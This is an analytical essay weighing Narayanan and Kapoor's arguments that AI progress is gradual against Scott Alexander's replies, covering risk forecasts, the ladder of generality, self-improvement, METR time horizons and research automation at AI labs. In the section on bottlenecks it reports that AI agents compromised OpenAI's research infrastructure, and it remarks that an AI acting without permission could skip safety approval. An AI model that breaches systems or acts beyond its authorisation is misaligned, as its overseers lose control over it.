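AI Snake Oil goes too far in concluding that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks. Its figure assumes that F and G answer different questions and that the judge mixes rare events with common ones. A judge who looked only at rare events would need far fewer forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because 300 events that really had a 1 per cent chance would all fail to happen only about 5 per cent of the time. The harder problem is that a good record on other rare events might be weak evidence of accuracy about extinction.

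The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to report a figure near the top of their range.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these particular numbers to justify policy, but they do not oppose forecasting in general. They see more use in forecasts of AI's economic effects, which people can check within a few years. They also largely accept Alexander's view that people can give probabilities for unique events.

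### Speculative risk, asteroids and nuclear war

The 2025 essay also distinguishes speculative risks from others. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a course that would either hit or miss, and the 2 per cent reflected imprecise measurements. Better measurements then resolved the question. The essay argues that nuclear war is different, because an analyst who puts its chance over the next decade at 10 per cent is mostly uncertain about events that have not happened yet, and further observation today would not help much.

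Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when the true risk may be zero and research could find out whether it is. They put catastrophic misalignment in this category, along with an impact by the asteroid YR4. The danger from misalignment depends on assumptions about how AI systems will behave, and research may show that those assumptions are false.

Alexander, in his reply for the AI Futures Project, rejects the distinction between the two categories. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 per cent and a quarter were above 40 per cent. Two groups of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. Learning existing facts that outsiders do not know, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could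 change the nuclear forecast, just as new measurements changed the forecast for the asteroid YR4.

Alexander is right that the risks of nuclear war and AI catastrophe both involve missing facts as well as undecided events. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on choices that companies and governments have yet to make, which no study of today's systems can reveal. But the disagreement about AI is much larger. Metaculus's upper quartile for nuclear war is 2.5 times its lower quartile, while in the 2022 tournament the AI experts' upper quartile for extinction was 48 times the lower. Alexander accepts that AI is the harder case and calls the difference a matter of degree.

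Alexander also replies that uncertainty doesn't justify acting as if a risk were zero. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about COVID-19. Some people extended the growth curve and expected a pandemic. Others, whom Cowen called "base-raters", thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world rarely changes that fast, even if they couldn't say what would stop the virus. Alexander argues that governments should have acted on their best guess at the time, since certainty might come too late.

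The comparison is only partly fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restricting AI development because of a speculative risk but want governments to fund research on AI risks and build early warning systems. COVID also had a reference class in earlier pandemics, as Alexander expects them to point out. But the example shows that the distinction between speculative and other risks leaves out the harm that waiting for better evidence can do. Astronomers could safely wait for more measurements of YR4 because it could not arrive before 2032, whereas every week of waiting in early 2020 let the virus spread. For AI, the harm depends on whether clear warnings will come before serious danger. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

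### An example with an unknown probability

The usual way to use a probability in policy is to multiply it by the size of the loss. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and a precaution would halve its probability, p. The precaution is worth buying if:

cost of precaution < ½ × p × $100 trillion

Suppose also that we know only that p is between 0.1 and 10 per cent. The expected saving is then between $50 billion and $5 trillion.

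| Cost of precaution | Worth it if p is 0.1%? | Worth it if p is 10%? | Worth it if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Yes | Yes | 0.02% |
| $1 trillion | No | Yes | 2% |
| $10 trillion | No | No | 20% |

The uncertainty makes a difference only for the precaution that costs $1 trillion, not for the cheapest and most expensive ones. Someone who thinks 0.1 and 10 per cent are equally likely to be right should use their average, 5.05 per cent, and buy the $1 trillion precaution. Even someone who gives the higher figure only a 20 per cent chance of being right should buy it, because the average is still just above 2 per cent. High estimates therefore strongly affect this kind of calculation even when people consider them unlikely, which supports Alexander's point.

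The calculation does not depend on treating extinction as an infinite loss. Narayanan and Kapoor object to that assumption because it would justify any precaution, whatever its downsides. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer to the $1 trillion case, which is that the precaution's effect is also unknown. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of halving p and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by half. On average it would then reduce p by only a tenth, so it would barely pay for itself even if p were 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions on AI development could backfire in this way, and they prefer measures that help whether the risk is large or small.

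A reader commented under the 2024 essay that this uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restrictions are likely to increase it. Their remaining argument is political. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. But reasonable people can also reject the belief that the risk is negligible, and if they are right, a decision not to restrict AI exposes them to a danger they never accepted.

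## The ladder of generality

Chapter 5 looks for evidence about how near AGI is in the history of computing, which it pictures as a ladder. Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* defines a higher rung as one where a programmer needs less effort to get a computer to do a new task, and the same effort covers more tasks. The ladder therefore measures human work rather than how clever the machine is. At the imagined top is a system that can do everything as soon as someone switches it on, so nobody has to develop applications.

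The book's ladder has a floor and six rungs. To see how they differ, suppose a company receives thousands of customer letters and wants to separate the complaints from the praise.

### From tabulating machines to typed instructions

The ladder of generality starts with special-purpose hardware, which engineers build for a single job. Herman Hollerith's tabulating machines, which the United States used for its 1890 census, counted holes in punched cards. A company could count complaint letters the same way, but a clerk would first have to read each one and punch a card for it. To automate the sorting, an engineer would have to design another machine, which would be useless for anything else.

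Programmable computers are the first rung. Operators of the Harvard Mark I fed it instructions on punched paper tape, so they could give it a new job by changing the tape instead of building a new machine. With such a machine, someone at the company would still have to turn the letters into numbers and write out every step of comparing them with a list of angry words.

Stored-program computers, one rung up, keep their instructions in the same memory as their data, so users can switch between jobs in moments. Programmers can also write in a readable language, which another program translates for the machine. But programmers still have to think of the rules. A simple program might count words such as "excellent", subtract the number of words such as "broken", and treat any letter with a negative total as a complaint. It would miss "I waited three weeks and nobody answered", which contains neither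 kind of word, and programmers would have to write another rule for each such failure.

With machine learning, the company supplies examples instead of rules. People label a few thousand letters, and an algorithm finds a weight for each word:

score = w₁ × (uses of word 1) + w₂ × (uses of word 2) + …

The algorithm adjusts the weights until most of the labelled complaints score above zero and most of the praise scores below it. Kapoor and Narayanan's example of this rung is a 1999 program that learned to recognise spam, a similar task. Staff no longer need to know which words signal a complaint, but they have to label the letters and decide which features the algorithm will use. The formula counts words and ignores their order, so it gives "not good, terrible" and "not terrible, good" the same score.

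Deep learning uses a network with many layers, which can learn useful features, including patterns in word order, without people having to specify them. The company needs more labelled letters and more computing power than before, and someone has to design the network.

Pretrained models make most of that labelling unnecessary. A developer trains a network on a huge amount of text, usually by having it predict missing words. Nobody has to label this text, because the missing words are the answers. The model learns a good deal about how people express annoyance, so the company can adapt it with perhaps a few hundred labelled letters. The developer pays for the expensive training once, and everyone who adapts the model benefits.

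Instruction-tuned models are the sixth rung, the highest in the book. Developers make them by further training a pretrained model on examples of requests and good responses. An employee can then paste in the letters and type, "Say whether each of these is a complaint or praise." Somebody should still check a sample and decide how to classify a letter that praises the product but complains about the delivery. But the same model will translate the letters or draft replies if the employee types a different instruction.

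This job can hardly get any easier, since a person only has to type one sentence, but other jobs still take almost as much effort as before. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this difference in the caption to their diagram, where they write that higher rungs reduce effort "for some tasks".

### What the history supports

The book's ladder of generality combines claims about the past with guesses about the future. In passages quoted by Understanding AI, AI Snake Oil rejects the division of AI into "general" and "not general", and describes the history of AI as "a gradual increase in generality". The letters example supports this, since each rung removed only some of the work. But the word "gradual" can still mislead, because neighbouring rungs can be far apart. The move from labelled examples to typed instructions reduced weeks of work to a minute, and did so for thousands of tasks at once.

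The history also supports the claim that no rung so far has been the point at which AI became general, although people have often expected one to be. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who already had programmable machines, hoped ten people could make significant progress in two months towards what is now called AGI. Researchers later treated the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as the great goal. Language models can now arguably pass it, but few people think this settled anything. Kapoor and Narayanan compare researchers to mountaineers who keep reaching false summits.

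Repeated mistaken claims to have reached the top of the ladder are a good reason to distrust the next one, but they don't prove that every future rung will be like the earlier ones. Something can grow gradually and still cross a threshold, as a pile of uranium does when someone adds the last piece needed for a chain reaction.

Kapoor and Narayanan write that nobody knows which of today's innovations will lead to the next rung or how many rungs remain, and that the current approach might turn out to be a dead end. Researchers have misjudged the field's direction before, neglecting neural networks for decades before these became the basis of every rung from deep learning upwards. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that researchers are again crowding around one idea, the transformer, which is the type of network behind most language models. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than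 a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

A dead end is a real possibility, but nobody can say how likely it is. Nobody knows how many rungs are left either. There might be twenty, or only one.

This makes it hard to defend the authors' 2024 remark that "we're not very high up", because we can't tell whether we are near the top of a ladder without knowing its height. The remark makes better sense as a judgement about how much of the world's work still needed people in 2024. On that reading it was fair, since a chatbot could sort the company's letters but could not run the office that received them. But that judgement describes only one year, and we can't be sure from history how long it will stay true.

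### Why the authors say AGI is not a milestone

In the book, Narayanan and Kapoor say that no rung has made AI general. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, from May 2025, argues that no future level of capability will suddenly change AI's effect on the economy or how dangerous it is. It contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded, and its use changed world politics almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor immediately important.

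They support the first part by sorting the many definitions of AGI into three kinds and finding a fault in each.

| What the definition is about | Example | The authors' objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the world | OpenAI's 2018 definition: systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work" | It describes the state of the world, so nobody can test a system for it in a laboratory |
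| What happens inside the system | Whether it understands causes, plans and learns as people do | Researchers cannot reliably observe this |
| Behaviour in tests | A Metaculus question that defines parity with humans by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science | Developers can raise test scores without making a system more useful |

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to define AGI by its effects, because they study effects. But they see a problem with this definition, because the effects depend on other people's decisions. For example, AI cannot do the whole job of a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on patients, and they think society should not allow that, however capable the system is.

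The essay also includes a thought experiment about o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025 and trained to search the web and use other software while it reasons. The economist Tyler Cowen thought o3 was AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. The thought experiment involves a perfected o3 with the same design, which always finds the right web page and can download and run any code it needs. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and beat everyone. The essay accepts that such a system would arguably be AGI. Yet the system could not learn a skill from experience without further training. If one user explained an unfamiliar piece of software to it, the next user would have to explain it again. The essay predicts that it would fail badly at many real jobs.

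This is a convincing case against the label. A company's declaration that it has built AGI tells a government or a business very little by itself. But the faults in these definitions do not show that capability thresholds are unimportant, and AI Snake Oil accepts that some could matter. It says that self-improving AI could bring "some discontinuities in impact" and that society needs early warning of it. It argues that AGI is the wrong thing to watch for, because AGI and self-improving AI could each arrive without the other.

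In their September 2025 guide, published in AI as Normal Technology, they say they plan to develop their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a system that detects when agents cross thresholds for "transformative real-world impacts" in particular fields. They regard crossing such a threshold as necessary but not always sufficient for a large impact.

The defensible form of the claim is that AI will cross many thresholds at different times. This is less reassuring about catastrophe than about the economy, because automating most jobs would require AI to cross a great many of them. People who fear a power-seeking system are worried about only a few, such as hacking and AI research, whatever else the system can do.

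### Why a higher rung leaves work to do

Each rung reduces the effort of making a computer do something new, but this doesn't mean the effort will eventually reach zero. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it nearly has in some fields. Large language models have made it fairly trivial to develop a translation program. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess and, by playing against itself, became better than any person within hours.

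Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which led to better software. This took more than two decades because a mistake on the road, unlike a losing move in chess, can kill someone, so developers could not safely make each round of driving much bigger than the last.

Less dangerous work has obstacles too. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so a developer may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company. Firms may not want to share private data, and in fields such as healthcare the law may forbid it. General methods have not removed the need for ordinary programming either. Social media companies use increasingly general machine learning to choose what each user sees, but the surrounding software can still contain about a million lines of code.

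An instruction-tuned model can sort the company's letters, but somebody must still collect them, protect the customers' personal details, send each complaint to the right department and make sure it gets an answer.

Kapoor and Narayanan therefore use the ladder only for progress in AI methods. They treat building products and spreading them through society as separate, slower processes. These are easy to confuse with progress in methods. Paul Ohm's review for Jotwell, for example, describes the ladder as a metaphor for the slow, society-wide work of turning inventions into useful tools and getting people to adopt them. On Kapoor and Narayanan's account, methods could climb the ladder quickly while products and habits lagged far behind, so a fast climb wouldn't contradict their view of the economy.

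AI Snake Oil's argument about applications has weakened in one respect since early 2025, because AI now writes much of the software that surrounds a model. The remaining obstacles are those that better code cannot remove, such as unwritten knowledge, legal limits, the consequences of mistakes, and the gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably.

### Reasoning models and agents

The book's ladder stops at instruction-tuned models. Since then developers have introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and agents, which use other software to carry out a task from start to finish. By the book's definition, either is a new rung if it reduces the human effort needed for a new task or allows more tasks for the same effort.

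In the December 2024 newsletter post *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Kapoor, Narayanan and Benedikt Ströbl expected reasoning models to help most where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and coding. A model can use written steps much as a person uses pen and paper, and checking a solution is often easier than finding one. They saw less reason to expect gains in writing or translation, where thinking for longer cannot supply an idiom the model has never encountered.

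Early results from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, fitted this pattern. Its exam scores improved greatly in mathematics and physics, less in biology and hardly at all in English. The post predicted that such methods "could lead to rapid capability increases in the short term", though unevenly across fields.

The case for giving reasoning models their own rung is therefore weak. They made it possible to solve many difficult problems with a typed request, but they changed almost nothing about a job like sorting letters, which was already easy.

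The case for counting agents as a rung is stronger. An instruction-tuned chatbot needs someone to paste in the letters and act on the results. An agent with access to the company's systems can fetch the letters, write a program to sort them, test it and forward the complaints. Agents therefore remove human work from a wide range of tasks, which is what *AI Snake Oil* says a rung does.

Narayanan and Kapoor have been more cautious. In the May 2025 essay they called tool use o3's "key innovation" and thought that perfecting it would need only engineering and more training, but they considered learning from experience an open research problem. In the main essay they warned that what looks like a single missing step may turn out to be several. For example, people often say that AGI needs only "sample-efficient learning", the ability to learn from a few examples, as if one discovery would provide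 it. Language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks.

A case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to measure human effort. In May, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in their newsletter that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. If people wrote much of it, they did a lot of work for one task, which would place the project lower on the ladder than "single prompt" suggests. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the agents' logs, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the agents had copied from the simple operating systems that students often write and post online. Even so, the five saw the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

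### How high AI has climbed since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor's examples show how much has changed since they judged AI "not very high up" the ladder in their book. In May 2025 they noted that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel. A year later they were discussing agents that had reportedly built an operating system.

The amount of human work a feat requires is better evidence of generality than how impressive the feat is. A chess program can beat every human player, but a programmer has to change it before it can play another game. An agent that can start a new kind of job when someone types new instructions is higher on the ladder, even if it does each job worse than a specialised program would.

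The ladder's height also differs between fields. A computer can check answers in mathematics and coding, so a model can test ideas there without waiting for patients to recover or a tax reform to take effect. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the main essay that much of the most valuable new knowledge will require experiments on people or organisations, which societies will not allow AI developers to expand rapidly. The pace of progress in mathematics or coding is therefore weak evidence about the pace in medicine or economic policy, and vice versa.

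Success in these fields alone therefore does not show that AI is general. But "not very high up" poorly describes AI at the end of 2026, when agents can work through long projects with little help. Either AI was already higher on the ladder in 2024 than *AI Snake Oil* claimed, or it has climbed very quickly since, and neither possibility suggests that there is plenty of time.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already addressed news of this kind in their September 2025 guide. They wrote that "a new breakthrough announced tomorrow" should not make anyone more sceptical of their views, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. This is a fair defence of their economic thesis, which never depended on AI progress stalling, but not of their 2024 remark, which was about capabilities. Any readers of chapter 5 who felt reassured because powerful AI seemed many rungs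 away now need a different reason to feel that way.

### Order, distance and speed

A ladder shows the order of the steps. It does not show how far apart they are or how fast anyone is climbing, so gradual progress is compatible with an early arrival. The time to the top depends on two numbers:

time remaining = rungs remaining × average time per rung

Climbing ten rungs at one year each would take ten years, less than the fifteen needed to climb three rungs at five years each. Someone could therefore agree with AI Snake Oil that AI was low on the ladder in 2024 and still expect it to reach the top sooner than someone who thought it was nearly there would.

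The past gives only a rough idea of the speed. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the first five examples below for their diagram. The last two are well-known early cases of the remaining rungs.

| Rung | Example | Year | Years since previous example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose hardware | Hollerith's tabulating machine | 1890 | – |
| Programmable computers | Harvard Mark I | 1944 | 54 |
| Stored-program computers | IBM System/360 | 1964 | 20 |
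| Machine learning | Spam filter | 1999 | 35 |
| Deep learning | Image-recognition network | 2012 | 13 |
| Pretrained models | OpenAI's first GPT model | 2018 | 6 |
| Instruction-tuned models | OpenAI's InstructGPT | 2022 | 4 |

Seven examples are too few to show reliably that the climb is accelerating, even though the last gaps are much shorter than the first. The pattern also depends partly on the choice of examples. Engineers had stored-program computers running by the late 1940s, and researchers wrote programs that learned from experience in the 1950s. Using those dates, machine learning follows within about a decade, and deep learning takes more than fifty years after that. The dates do show that a new rung doesn't always take decades.

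In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee anticipates a version of this objection. Even if nothing special happens when AI "achieves AGI", he writes, exponential growth in computing power might still produce systems far more capable than people. He answers that AI also needs data, which, unlike computing power, is useful only for particular purposes. Texts about French literature, for example, will not help a model design rockets.

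This is a good reason to expect slow progress where data come from building rockets or treating patients. It is a weaker reason where a system can produce its own practice material and check the results, as AlphaZero did in chess and as a model can do with a proof checker in mathematics. The climb may therefore be slow in some fields and very fast in others. AI research probably falls in between, because a computer can score many of its experiments automatically but the larger ones are expensive.

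The speed matters to the argument about catastrophe because gradual progress helps by giving people time to react. If rungs are ten years apart, researchers can study how one kind of system fails, and governments can pass laws about it, before the next kind appears. If they are a year or two apart, regulators may still be writing rules for chatbots while companies are giving agents access to their accounts. The ladder can't be used to predict how far apart future rungs will be, though METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tries to measure the pace of progress by the length of the tasks these systems can complete.

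## Self-improving AI and limits on the speed of progress

Estimates of the pace of progress usually assume that people will keep doing most of the research. Many people who fear a catastrophe expect AI to take over that work and then improve faster than anyone can respond. Alexander and his colleagues treat this process, called recursive self-improvement, as the main reason to expect superintelligence soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think recursive self-improvement may be possible, but they expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually.

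### The loop and the book's answer

The feared sequence runs as follows.

1. A company builds an AI system that does AI research about as well as the company's own staff.
2. The company runs thousands of copies of it, which work day and night.
3. The copies find better training methods, and the company uses these to train a more capable system.
4. The new system is a better researcher than the old one, so it finds the next improvements sooner.
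5. The cycle repeats until AI is far more capable than people.

Such a loop would take away the time that gradual progress gives people to react.

In passages from *AI Snake Oil* quoted by Understanding AI, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that programmers have been automating their own work for decades. Early programmers wrote in binary code. Compilers removed most of that labour by translating more readable languages, such as Fortran, into binary. Cloud services later reduced setting up a server from hours of work to a few clicks, and generative AI now turns English descriptions into code. Lee adds that Meta used its older Llama models to produce training data for Llama 3.1. Because computers have helped to build better AI for so long, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more automation to continue this acceleration without a sudden break. Lee suspects that by the time AGI arrives, developers will have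 automated so much of their work that AGI will have little left to speed up.

The history is accurate, but Lee's conclusion does not follow from it. Suppose that machines do their share of a project instantly, so only the human share takes time:

speed-up = 1 / (share of the work that people still do)

If automated work took no time, automating half of a job would double its speed. Going from 98 to 99 per cent would also double it, from 50 times the original speed to 100 times. The biggest gains would therefore come at the end, and once people did none of the work, they would no longer limit the speed. The actual gains would be smaller, because machines take time and experiments need scarce chips. But compilers and cloud services always left people to decide what to try next, so the history of programming has no example of what happens when people no longer make that decision.

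### Self-play and self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some capabilities require more than good research. Much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot write it down. A nurse, for example, may sense that a patient is getting worse before any instrument shows it. They argue that AI will eventually need to work with people for long periods to acquire such knowledge. Society's limits on experiments such as drug trials would also slow AI's progress.

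The authors' favourite illustration is the contrast between AlphaZero's few hours of self-play and the two decades that self-driving cars needed because their mistakes can kill. A line of arithmetic shows how the danger slows a car's learning:

expected accidents = miles driven × accidents per mile

A self-driving car developer that wants to drive ten times as many miles without causing more accidents must first cut the accident rate per mile by 90%. Its supply of driving data can therefore grow only as fast as its cars become safer. AlphaZero, by contrast, could play as many games as its chips allowed because losing a game harms no one.

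Self-driving cars must also handle many rare situations that developers discover only on public roads. Waymo worked for more than a decade before it launched driverless taxis in Phoenix, and in 2024 its cars still needed occasional help from remote operators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have a harder time, because it will have to learn to act in the social world as well as the physical one.

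These limits would slow an AI doctor much more than an AI that improves training methods, whose experiments run on computers. For AI research, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on the tendency of researchers to crowd around popular ideas. Their 2025 essay notes that the number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but it is not clear that central ideas change any faster. They leave open whether AI systems doing research would be less prone to crowding. A system trained on existing papers might share the preferences of the people who wrote them. But thousands of cheap copies of such a system could try the unfashionable ideas that people avoid to protect their careers.

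### How teenagers learn to drive

In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander notes that teenagers can learn to drive by practising now and then over several months, and that the quickest manage tolerably well within 20 hours. He argues that self-driving cars took two decades because their software was data-inefficient, needing far more experience than a person to learn the same skill, and not because the world limits how quickly driving can be learned. He sees no reason why AI should not become more data-efficient, or why it should stop at the human level. He makes the same argument about social knowledge. ChatGPT was having a few hundred million conversations a day when he wrote, and a more efficient learner could learn a great deal from them.

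The comparison makes the teenager seem like a faster learner than he is, because it leaves out the sixteen years he has already spent learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. But AI can also bring general knowledge to a new task, because developers train models on huge amounts of text and video before teaching them anything specific. Alexander is probably right that the slow progress of self-driving cars doesn't show a permanent limit on how fast AI can learn.

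However quickly a car learns to drive, proving that it is safe takes many miles. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. To be 95 per cent confident that a car does no worse than one death per 100 million miles, its developer would need about 300 million miles without a death. Similarly, even a brilliant AI scientist would have to wait to see whether a patient's cancer came back. Greater data efficiency cannot remove such delays, so Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case about medicine and transport. Their case is weaker for a system that acts without permission, because it would not need to prove to a regulator that its plans were safe.

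### Gradual progress that is also fast

Alexander agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI won't start to improve itself at a single moment. But he points out that an exponential curve has no breaks either, and he compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down, to show that continuous change can still be steep.

The disagreement is therefore about whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose AI's capability, on some suitable scale, takes twelve months to double, and each later doubling takes a fixed fraction or multiple of the time the previous one took.

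| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|
| Half as long | 23 months |
| 80 per cent as long | 40 months |
| The same | 60 months |
| 25 per cent longer | 98 months |

None of these paths contains a jump, yet the fastest takes less than a quarter as long as the slowest. Better AI researchers shorten the time between doublings, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the cost of testing them lengthen it. The long history of automation shows that both effects exist, but we can't tell from it which will be stronger when AI does most of the research.

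### Bottlenecks outside the AI system

In their September 2025 guide, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they say little about self-improvement because they do not expect it to lead to superintelligence. Their main argument, which does not depend on how fast AI improves itself, is that the decisive obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the system, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. A company with a better algorithm still needs permission to see hospital records and government approval for a drug. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power should be external.

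Alexander replies that the self-improvement loop needs very few users. AI companies face little regulation of how they use their own models, know them better than anyone else and can adopt each new version at once, so slow adoption elsewhere would not hold up their research. This is a strong reply about research, but it does not show that a more capable AI could overcome the obstacles it met afterwards. Alexander expects the companies to use superintelligence to overcome those obstacles too, for example by influencing the officials who stand in the way.

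Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published that September, says staff discovered in July that AI agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. The company shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In August it placed tighter security rules on its Astra models, after early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but researchers used the freed chips for other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. People could still slow a particular project from outside the AI system, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But they had much less effect on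 the total amount of this research, and the restrictions depended on the company choosing to impose them.

### METR's time horizons

METR tests AI agents mostly on software tasks and describes the difficulty of each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

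probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. A model with a five-hour horizon therefore fails half of the tasks that take a person five hours, which makes it unreliable for them. The model itself may finish such a task in minutes.

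*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in under ten months and a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22. At the older pace, reaching those lengths would take about 18 and 43 months.

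The estimates are less certain for long tasks than for short ones. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks that METR thought would take a person eight hours or more, and METR used estimates for the other 26. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but within weeks she considered that forecast much too conservative.

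A doubling of the time horizon also represents more progress at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so part of the earlier growth looks more impressive than it was. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily each time the human time doubles, so the finding does not explain away the rapid growth of 2026.

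AI models are weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed METR's new tests and was not surprised by the results. This weakness matters for self-improvement because researchers have to choose which ideas to pursue long before they know which will work.

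The tasks behind METR's graph are mostly about software, and each is self-contained. A project that takes a person several months usually involves colleagues, changing instructions and decisions that no test has scored. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common reading of the graph as a forecast of when AI will replace office workers in general.

### Research automation inside OpenAI

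OpenAI's figures come from the company's own work rather than a set of test problems. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a member of the research staff worked. In September the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

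OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a sequel published in November, estimates how often agents finish research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results.

| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March 2026 | Completed without human help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
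| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The estimates also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 of AI a day, and that OpenAI still called people central to AI development. In the September report, high-level planning was only a tiny part of agents' output.

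These numbers are far below METR's. The best public models complete about half of METR's 27-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's graph were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predicted.

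Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do alone in an office, where instructions are vague and the software is unfamiliar. It is weaker evidence that progress is slow, because researchers tend to give their agents harder work as the agents improve, which holds down the success rate. Even so, the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. The figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI estimated how long a person would have taken, and for its September analysis it used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome.

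Neither METR's time horizons nor OpenAI's success rates measure how much AI's help with research speeds up AI progress. An agent can finish twice as many tasks without doubling the number of good ideas, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures. As agents take over the easier tasks, the ones they cannot do take up more of the researchers' time, and computing power remains limited. Both measures also cover only work on computers, so they cannot test Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about obstacles in the outside world.

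### How much faster Anthropic is progressing

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the loop itself. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

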